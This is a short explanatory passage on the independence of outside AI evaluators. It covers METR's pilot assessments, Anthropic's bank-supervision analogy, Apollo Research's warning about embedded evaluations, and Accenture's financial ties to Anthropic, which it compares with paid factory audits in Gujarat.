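Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also influence what evaluators write. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of internal models at several companies. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, which are among the things the public would most like to see. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure next time.

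Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for an authority that the bank cannot dismiss and that can restrict its business. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides how to respond and could end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

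Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but some of the audit firms in Gujarat also had other income, and a given firm still reported more favourably on the factories that chose and paid it.
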